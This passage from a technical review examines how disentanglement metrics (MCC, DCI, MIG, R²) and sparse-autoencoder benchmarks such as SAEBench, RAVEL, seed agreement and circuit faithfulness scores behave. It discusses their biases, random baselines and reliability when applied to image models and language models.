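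| Code | MCC | Linear R² and InfoE | InfoM | InfoC | T-MEX errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (s, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicated (s, s, c, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Packed (4s+c, constant) | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | 2 |
| Rotated (s+c, s−c) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The rotated code's MCC of 0.71 is the lowest possible for any rotation of two independent factors with equal variance, because one of the two pairings always has correlations at least that high. With two factors, an MCC of 0.7 can therefore mean complete mixing, even though it may look like partial success. InfoC is undefined for the packed code because removing the constant leaves one dimension, which makes the formula 0/0.

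### Four requirements that no score meets

Joshi and colleagues tested these scores in 2026 on codes built by formula, as Carbonneau and colleagues had done for older scores. Their main addition was to vary the factors as well as the code, making the factors independent, correlated, or tied together by exact rules.

They illustrate the last case with an electrical circuit. Its temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured, but temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code that stores only temperature and current loses no information, although it has two dimensions for four factors.

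They require a score to have four properties:

- Correlation between the factors should not change it if the encoder stays the same.
- It should be perfect when the code keeps every freely varying factor, and lower when one is missing.
- Extra dimensions should not change it if the code recovers the same factors equally well.
- It should be close to 0 for a code unrelated to the factors.

Most experiments used five or ten factors and 1,000 samples. Their verdicts were:

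| Score | Correlation | Missing factors | Extra dimensions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| R² | passes | partly | fails | passes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | fails | partly |
| MIG | fails | fails | fails | partly |
| T-MEX | partly | fails | fails | partly |

The overview figure's caption describes R² as robust to extra dimensions, but this table marks it as "fails". The experiments support the table, since R² fell sharply for one kind of longer, nonlinear code.

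The pass for correlation also holds only for codes that keep all the factors, where R² is 1 whatever the correlation. If a code has dropped a factor, R² rises with correlation, because the remaining factors help predict the missing one. Joshi and colleagues observed this themselves, and the same weakness led Yao and colleagues to propose T-MEX.

### Correlation makes mixed codes look separate

For MCC, the effect of correlation follows from a short formula. Take two factors with unit variance and correlation ρ, and the mixed code (v_1 + εv_2, εv_1 + v_2) with ε between 0 and 1. The correlation between each factor and its own dimension is

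(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With the same encoder (ε = 0.5), MCC is 0.89 for independent factors, 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9, and 0.999 when ρ is 0.99. As ρ approaches 1, the two factors become almost the same variable, so any mixture of them correlates strongly with both. In experiments with random linear mixes, MCC reached 0.97. By this formula, MCC for such mixtures only approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1, whereas Yao and colleagues had written that it would equal 1.

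Joshi and colleagues state the result for linearly entangled codes in general, but the rotated code is an exception because its second dimension, s−c, cancels what the factors have in common. Its MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, and approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. Correlation between the factors can therefore raise or lower MCC, depending on the code.

DCI disentanglement distinguished separate codes from mixed ones more clearly, but nearly every mixed code scored close to 0, so a researcher whose theorem allows linear mixes would conclude that the method had failed. The MIG of a perfect code fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose to 0.99, in line with the loss derived in the previous section.

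### Missing factors

Joshi and colleagues next removed ten factors from the code one at a time, keeping the rest intact. MCC stayed at 1 even when only one factor was left, because their version averages over the matched pairs and the one remaining pair matches perfectly. An easy fix is to divide by the number of factors, as in the formula given earlier, which would yield 0.1 in that case.

R² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept. The paper is inconsistent about DCI disentanglement. According to the caption of the overview figure, the score is perfect even when nine of ten factors are gone, and a proof in the appendix supports this. But the section on the experiment describes a steady decline.

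The two accounts probably differ in how they scale the importances. In the proof, a factor missing from the code has no importance for any dimension and drops out of the weighted average. With Eastwood and colleagues' scaling, a missing factor's importances still sum to 1 across the dimensions. If five of ten factors are missing and their importance is spread evenly, each dimension has a share of 0.5 for its own factor and 0.1 for each missing one. Disentanglement is then 0.35, compared with 1 under the proof's scaling.

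When one factor was the cube of another, leaving it out of the code lost no information, and R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1. But when the code contained both factors, DCI fell slightly below 1 even for a perfect encoder, because a decision tree can predict either factor from either dimension.

Omitting a factor that could be computed from two others, as voltage can be from current and resistance, was not counted as harmless under any of the metrics. Joshi and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of all the metrics. For R² and DCI, it may be a limitation of the predictor, since a predictor that had learned to multiply current by resistance would recover the voltage exactly.

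### Longer codes

With twice as many dimensions as factors, the scores still distinguished codes that mix factors from codes that separate them, but problems appeared as the number of dimensions grew further. For codes in which every dimension is a different linear mix of five factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many.

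Chance alignment probably explains much of this. If the mixes point in random directions, the best of eight mixes typically has a correlation of about 0.75 with a given factor, and the best of 50 about 0.9. A predictor can rely on these few nearly clean dimensions and ignore the rest. A score of 0.80 is therefore partly accurate as a description of what the code offers, but it is misleading as a comparison with a shorter code that mixes the factors in the same way.

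MCC had the opposite problem with codes that spread each factor over several dimensions of its own, such as a sine and a cosine. It fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to 0.65 with ten, even though every factor remained recoverable. This is because MCC matches each factor to only one dimension, and each dimension holds less information about the factor as more are used. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 for these codes. Among the longer codes, only those with rescaled copies left all the scores unchanged.

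### High scores for noise

The last test used random numbers as the code. With half as many dimensions as samples, MCC was 0.83. Joshi and colleagues explain such values with a calculation that has four steps:

1. Two unrelated variables rarely have a correlation of exactly 0 in a sample. With n samples, the correlation varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n.
2. MCC doesn't use a typical correlation. For each factor, it looks for the best of D dimensions, so it picks out the largest of D accidents.
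3. The chance that a bell-shaped variable exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2). The largest of D values lies about where this chance is 1/D, which gives t = √(2 ln D).
4. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives √(2 ln D / n).

The rule that two factors can't share a dimension barely matters when there are many more dimensions than factors, because each factor can still be matched to almost any of the D dimensions.

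This formula gives only 0.48 for the case where Joshi and colleagues observed 0.83, which had ten dimensions and 20 samples. The best of ten chance correlations over 20 samples averages about 0.42, and no matching can raise the average above that. They set aside a fifth of the data to test the scores that need a predictor, and may have computed MCC on that fifth as well. That would leave four samples, which is about the number that would produce an MCC of around 0.8. The bias is real, but at this ratio it is probably about half as large as the published figure.

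They also conclude that the ratio of dimensions to samples governs the bias and warn against MCC when it exceeds 0.1. Their own formula doesn't support this rule, because it contains only the logarithm of D:

| Dimensions | Samples | Ratio | √(2 ln D / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A code with 4,096 dimensions and 400 samples has about a hundred times the ratio of dimensions to samples of a code with ten dimensions and 100 samples, but about the same bias. This matters for language models, where codes are very long and some researchers now apply MCC to sparse autoencoders. A few hundred samples are too few for such long codes, but several thousand may be enough even if the ratio is still well above 0.1.

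R² stayed near 0 for noise because it measures prediction on new data, where accidental correlations don't help. DCI disentanglement was moderately too high when there were few samples.

### The checklist

Joshi and colleagues released their tests as an evaluation suite, together with advice for anyone who reports these scores:

- Compare the number of dimensions with the number of samples before trusting MCC.
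- Compute every score on a random or constant code of the same size and report the result as a baseline.
- Find out whether the factors are correlated, and whether the code has more or fewer dimensions than there are factors.
- With independent factors and equally many dimensions, use MCC, R² or DCI disentanglement.
- With correlated factors, prefer R².
- With longer codes, use several scores and compare them with those of a code that has as many dimensions as factors.

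The random baseline is the most useful item because it measures the bias directly and doesn't depend on a rule about ratios. Preferring R² has a drawback, since R² can't detect whether the factors are linearly mixed. It shows only that the information is there, so someone whose theorem guarantees separate factors would still need something like T-MEX to check the separation.

The study includes no trained encoders, so it can't show how often real networks produce these failures. It also leaves out stochastic encoders, such as those in VAEs, and categorical factors, such as shape, although both are common in work on the standard image data sets.

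## 2023 to 2026: scoring the features of language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. On the common view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, many researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) since 2023 to look for cleaner units. An SAE rewrites the list x as a sum,

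x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j,

in which each d_j is a learned direction and almost all of the z_j are 0. (The formula omits a constant.) The values z_j form a code, and researchers call its dimensions latents or features. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B may have about 65,000 latents, with 20 to 200 of them active on a typical token.

As with VAEs, researchers hope that each SAE latent carries one factor. But nobody has a list of the factors behind ordinary text, so the available scores rely on substitutes for the labels. Some use small domains where the features are known. Others use a few labelled concepts, explanations written by another language model, or comparison with a second SAE trained from a different seed.

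### Known features in small worlds

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The moves determine the board, so a program can label every position with facts such as whether there is a knight on F3, and then check whether the latents track them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, cite that study's result that SAEs found considerably more structure in a trained chess model than in one with random weights, which many later scores did not reproduce. They doubt that board games resemble language in the relevant way, because a rare word marks a rare concept, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

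Other groups replace the language model with a formula, as Carbonneau and colleagues did for image codes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features and added up about 20 of them at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on the sums, with the right number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, learned a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four reconstructed 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.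 Good reconstruction, which most papers on new SAE designs report first, is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

### Labelled concepts

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight measures and has become the standard test suite. The simplest measure is sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a labelled concept, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. It finds the k latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a logistic regression on them, and records the regression's accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, the measure resembles SAP without the subtraction, so a second latent that repeats the first doesn't lower the score.

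A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B scores about 0.72 with one latent. Guessing scores 0.5, but a better baseline is the 0.65 scored by the best single entry of the model's own activation vector. Karvonen and colleagues found that the measure separates SAE designs poorly because their scores fall in a narrow range.

### Editing one attribute

Labels also allow a test that correlation can't replace. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, ask whether one can change a single attribute of an entity inside a model and leave its other attributes alone. Karvonen and colleagues apply the test to SAEs like this:

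1. Encode the token "Paris" in one sentence and the token "Tokyo" in another.
2. Choose a set of latents and overwrite the values for Paris with those for Tokyo.
3. Decode the result, put it back into the model and let the model continue the sentence.
4. Record how often the intended attribute changes (cause), so that the model now places Paris in Japan, and how often the other attributes stay as they were (isolation), so that people in Paris still speak French.
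5. Average the two.

A mask trained on 7,000 labelled examples determines which latents are used in step 2, and the score comes from 3,000 other examples. The test is strict because a city's attributes include both its country and its continent, which never vary independently in the real world.

Because the overall score averages cause and isolation, an edit that changes nothing gets about 0.5, with 0 on cause and nearly 1 on isolation. Copying every latent from Tokyo reverses the two scores and also averages about 0.5. The 0.71 scored by a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B is therefore less impressive than it looks. The best method that Karvonen and colleagues tried reached 0.87. It includes Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which uses the labels to rotate the model's activity before swapping any values. A version of DAS trained on several objectives at once also did best in the original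 RAVEL experiments, on Llama2-7B.

The four example codes show why the rotation helps. The next table gives the average accuracy of a one-dimension probe on "size is at least 2" and "colour is at least 2". It also gives the best edit score achievable by copying any set of dimensions from an observation that differs in both factors.

| Code | One-dimension probe | Edit score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate (s, c) | 1 | 1 |
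| Duplicated (s, s, c, c) | 1 | 1 |
| Packed (4s+c, constant) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Rotated (s+c, s−c) | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the packed code, copying the first dimension changes both factors. In the rotated code, copying one dimension usually produces a combination that is wrong for both factors, and the best edit copies either no dimensions or all of them. Undoing the rotation first would raise the score to 1. The duplicated code scores 1 only because the edit is allowed to change both copies of a factor.

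Two further SAEBench measures limit how many latents one may change, which brings compactness back in. Both set the N most relevant latents to zero. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example one in which all professors are men and all nurses are women. The program deletes the latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced data. The score is

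(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before).

If deletion raises the accuracy from 60% to 75% and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 90%, SCR is 0.5. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each class, such as dentist or architect, and then deletes the latents for one class. The score is the drop in accuracy of that class's classifier minus the average drop for the other classifiers.

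### Explanations written by a language model

These tests cover only concepts that somebody has labelled, a small fraction of what a language model represents. Automated interpretability scores can cover any latent. In SAEBench, one language model reads texts on which a latent is highly active and writes a short explanation. A judge model receives the explanation and 14 other texts and predicts which of them will activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score.

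Ten of the 14 texts are random, and most latents are inactive on most texts. A judge that always answered "none" would be right about 71% of the time, so a typical score of 0.84 is only about 13 points above that baseline. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts, which lowers the baseline to 50%, so their scores are not comparable with those from SAEBench.

Heap and colleagues mostly used a variant called fuzzing, in which the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. An older method, simulation, has a model predict how strongly the feature activates and correlates the predictions with the real values, but it costs much more.

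A high score shows that someone can describe when a latent is active. The latent still may not be modular, because a description can join two unrelated things. Heap and colleagues' explainer described one latent in a trained model as responding to the word "security" and also to "oz", probably for ounces. The score also doesn't show whether the model uses the latent or whether several other latents duplicate it.

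### Agreement between seeds

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose comparing SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds, much as Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking does for VAEs. Their version of MCC matches the learned directions of two SAEs by absolute cosine similarity, instead of matching code dimensions to factors.

The chance level of this version depends on the number of entries in each direction, not on the number of texts. In Song and colleagues' smallest experiment, with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs matched the true features at 0.97 and standard SAEs at 0.63. But two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions match at about 0.6, so the standard SAEs may have found almost none of the true features. For the language model Pythia-160M, where each direction has 768 entries and the SAE has 16,384 latents, random directions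 would agree at only about 0.14, while TopK SAEs reached about 0.80. Song and colleagues chose the settings of each SAE type by this same score, so 0.80 is the best result of a sweep, not a typical value.

Agreement varied widely around the average, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Pairs that agreed more also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired latents' explanations from 1 to 10, the 83% of pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

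SAEs can agree poorly with each other even when their features are correct. With 160 latents for 80 artificial features, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other, because different runs used their spare latents differently. SAEs can also agree on wrong features, which is harder to detect, as it was for VAEs. In a known fault called absorption, a latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on some words that start with S because more specific latents already represent that information. Sparsity favours absorption whatever the seed, so two SAEs can have the same fault and still agree.

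Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that two SAEs that reconstruct the data exactly must have the same directions, up to order and scale. The theorem assumes a particular set of k·C(D, k)² samples, where C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k active latents out of D. For the small experiment, with 16 latents and three active, that is 940,800 samples, but they used 50,000. For a real SAE the number is vastly larger, and the reconstruction is never exact. The theorem may help explain why TopK SAEs agree so well, but it doesn't guarantee this agreement.

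### Eight measures and how far they agree

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that none was best on every measure. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, did best on five of the eight measures at ordinary sparsity, although they reconstructed the model's activity less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, scored worse than the others on most measures, but they were the best at one-latent probing when more than 200 latents were active. Larger codes improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but they worsened SCR scores for most designs and made absorption more common. RAVEL and TPP scores were higher for codes with more than 400 active latents, well outside the usual range, but SCR scores were not.

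Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the measures into one score, because the measures have different scales and noise levels and users have different needs. Abdi and colleagues ranked image models by summing scores, and just one of those scores determined the winner, which illustrates the danger of combining measures.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures. Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, first tested whether the measures rank SAEs alike. For four SAEs of deliberately different kinds, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of levels, it was 0.08, or practically no agreement. Two versions of sparse probing, with k = 1 and k = 10, had a correlation of −0.4.

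In the image studies, metrics agreed less when the models varied more, because differences in code length made modularity and compactness scores diverge. With SAEs, metrics agree more when the SAEs vary more, probably because the differences between them then exceed the noise. Most papers on SAE design compare similar SAEs, where agreement is worst. Rank correlations across only four SAEs are very coarse, but another test in the audit supports the same conclusion. With three training seeds for each Matryoshka variant, only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, including one-latent probing, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

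Chanin also scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds for the evaluation. From the spread, the audit derives the smallest difference between two single scores that one can trust with 95% confidence:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Larger version of sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
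| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 deletions, two scores must differ by almost as much as the score itself before the difference means anything.

A repeatable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so the audit's last test uses SynthSAEBench-16k, a set of artificial activity built from 16,384 known features. Some features in it depend on others, as "dog" depends on "animal", and a few are far more common than the rest. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, computed how closely their directions matched the true ones, and correlated this with simulated versions of three measures:

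| Measure | Small setting | Medium setting | Large setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1, 4, 16 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP, N = 10, 100, 500 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR, N = 10, 100, 500 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores correlate with how well an SAE matches the true directions, but they saturate. On the easiest concepts with k = 16, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, while their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP correlated even more strongly with the true match when Chanin computed it on features that the SAEs were too small to represent, where it should not have correlated at all. SCR is a fairly good measure at small N but becomes misleading as N grows. Even at N = 10, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP with 500 deletions both fell as training went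 on.

Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. That weakens one of SAEBench's main findings, the Matryoshka design's lead, because both measures contributed to it. The design also led on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, however. The most reliable measure in the audit was the larger version of sparse probing, which uses 113 data sets instead of five.

### Random networks and random directions

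Joshi and colleagues advised researchers to compute every score on a random code as a baseline. For SAEs, researchers can create this baseline by randomising either the language model or the SAE.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The explanations fitted latents from the random networks nearly as well as latents from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. When, as a control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random input, the explanations' scores fell to around chance.

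In the random network used as a control, the SAEs seem to pick up particular words or parts of words, because even random weights turn the same word into similar activity each time. One latent responded to the word "papers", and another to the letters "lat" in "latimes" and "superlativeness". The judge is often right about what these latents do. The scores therefore accurately measure how well the latents can be described, but they are not evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned.

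Heap and colleagues suggest a simple measure, the entropy of a latent's activity over different tokens, that does separate trained networks from random ones. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts, and stayed lower in the random ones. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because it was highest in the control with random inputs.

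Some measures pass this control. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version on Pythia-1B and found that SAEs for the trained network scored clearly higher than those for the random network on sparse probing and SCR, only slightly higher on automated interpretability, and lower on TPP. Part of the advantage in sparse probing comes from the network and not the SAE, since a probe on all of the model's activity reached 94% accuracy in the trained network and 84% in the random one.

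Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the directions d_j stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learns to use them. In another, the encoder's weights stay random. The third, called soft-frozen, lets each direction move as long as its cosine with the starting value remains at least 0.8. These are results on Gemma-2-2B:

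| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |
| One-latent probing | 0.70 | not reported here | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true mainly of the soft-frozen version, which is hardly random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at a right angle to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, and with thousands of such directions the SAE can represent much of what it would have learned without the limit.

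The fully random directions are the fairer test, and their results are mixed. They reconstruct the model's activity much less accurately than the trained SAE does. On RAVEL, they keep between a third and a half of the trained SAE's advantage over making no edit, which scores about 0.5. On one-latent probing, they score no lower than the trained SAE, probably because at least one of 73,728 latents will correlate with any given concept. The random encoder scores 0.65, the same as the best single entry of the model's own activity. Seed agreement would easily distinguish the SAEs with random directions from trained ones, because two of them from different seeds would match at only about 0.1.

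### Three scores for circuits

Some researchers look for circuits instead of features. A circuit is a set of the network's components, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out one behaviour, such as working out which person's name completes a sentence. To score a circuit, researchers replace all signals from outside it and check whether the model's output stays about the same. The replacements can be signals from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros.

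Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested three such scores. One compares the full output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other two compare the margin between right and wrong answers, either in probabilities or in the raw values they are computed from. They took pairs of equal-sized circuits and measured which circuit gave the expected answer more often on 100 new prompts. They counted a misranking when a score ranked the worse circuit higher.

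The three scores misranked 16 to 18% of the pairs of circuits found by four automatic search methods in language models when signals from other prompts were used as replacements. With zeros as replacements, the divergence misranked 41%. The scores do not always fail on the same pairs, but a vote among them would not solve the problem, because all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of the comparisons.

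Many of these errors are small. In a separate experiment with circuits that Geng and colleagues altered by hand, half of the divergence's misrankings under ordinary replacement involved a difference of 1 percentage point or less, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts. But 333 of the 2,879 misrankings involved a difference of at least 5 points. The standard for judging the rankings is also not independent of the method, because Geng and colleagues replaced outside signals when they measured the answers too.

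They trace the errors to the replacements, which change the conditions under which the circuit works. For 100 persistent misrankings, they restored some of the model's original signals outside the two circuits, trying up to 50 selections in each case. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking, on new prompts as well.

### What carries over from image codes

As in 2018, "disentanglement" refers to several properties, so a claim that a new SAE is "more disentangled" is as ambiguous as it was for VAEs. SAEBench classifies unlearning, SCR and TPP as disentanglement metrics, while RAVEL's disentanglement score averages cause and isolation. Isolation is close to modularity. Absorption is a failure of compactness, since several latents share a factor that one latent should represent alone. SCR and TPP also reward compact codes, because they limit the number of deletions.

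The scores still depend on how one computes them, just as DCI changed with the regressor and MIG with the number of bins. For SAEs, the ranking can change with k, the number of deletions, or the signals that replace the rest of the network.

The biggest improvement is that researchers can edit a latent in a language model and see how the output changes. A latent may correlate perfectly with a concept even though the model represents that concept elsewhere and never uses the latent for it. Scores for image codes could not detect this, because they compared codes with labels and only a decoder used the codes. The circuit study is a warning that an edit can also put the model into a state that never occurs naturally, and its response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works.

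An image model had perhaps ten dimensions for five factors, so one could reasonably evaluate every dimension, but an SAE has tens of thousands of latents, and the labelled concepts involve only a few of them. DCI disentanglement is hard to interpret for such long codes because lengthening a mixed code can raise its score. Sparse probing avoids this problem by using only k latents, so it provides no information about the rest.

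The most fundamental difference may be that text has no known list of factors. Researchers could dispute a score on dSprites, but they knew that the dataset had five factors. For text, it is unclear whether "animal", "dog" and "poodle" are three factors or one. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of detail depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone. A larger SAE that splits "dog" into breeds may therefore be better or worse, depending on the user's task.

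### Should usefulness replace the scores?

If the right features depend on the task, one could skip the scores and measure how well SAEs do on tasks. This approach treats features as practical tools, so it matters little whether they are the true ones or whether another seed would have produced the same set. The results on tasks have so far been discouraging. Chanin cites one study in which plain logistic regression beat probes built on SAEs, including when data were scarce or labels noisy, and another in which prompting steered a model better than SAEs did. A Google DeepMind team reported similar problems on a safety-related task in 2025 and lowered the priority of its SAE research. Karvonen and colleagues also concede that simpler methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

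Song and colleagues accept that a single SAE is good enough for exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety need more than that, because a feature that disappears when the SAE is retrained with another seed may be an accident of training. Steering a model or removing a bias also assumes that the feature is well defined. This is a good argument for checking stability before relying on a particular feature, but it doesn't show that stable features are useful, since an SAE could learn the same features with every seed and still perform worse than logistic regression.

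Most of the tasks used to evaluate SAEs involve concepts that people have already labelled, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage against supervised methods. Results can also depend more on the language model than on the SAE. In SAEBench's unlearning test, which involves removing dangerous knowledge of biology, Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one of the existing test sets to make it usable. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might reveal concepts nobody thought to label, but none of SAEBench's eight measures tests this.
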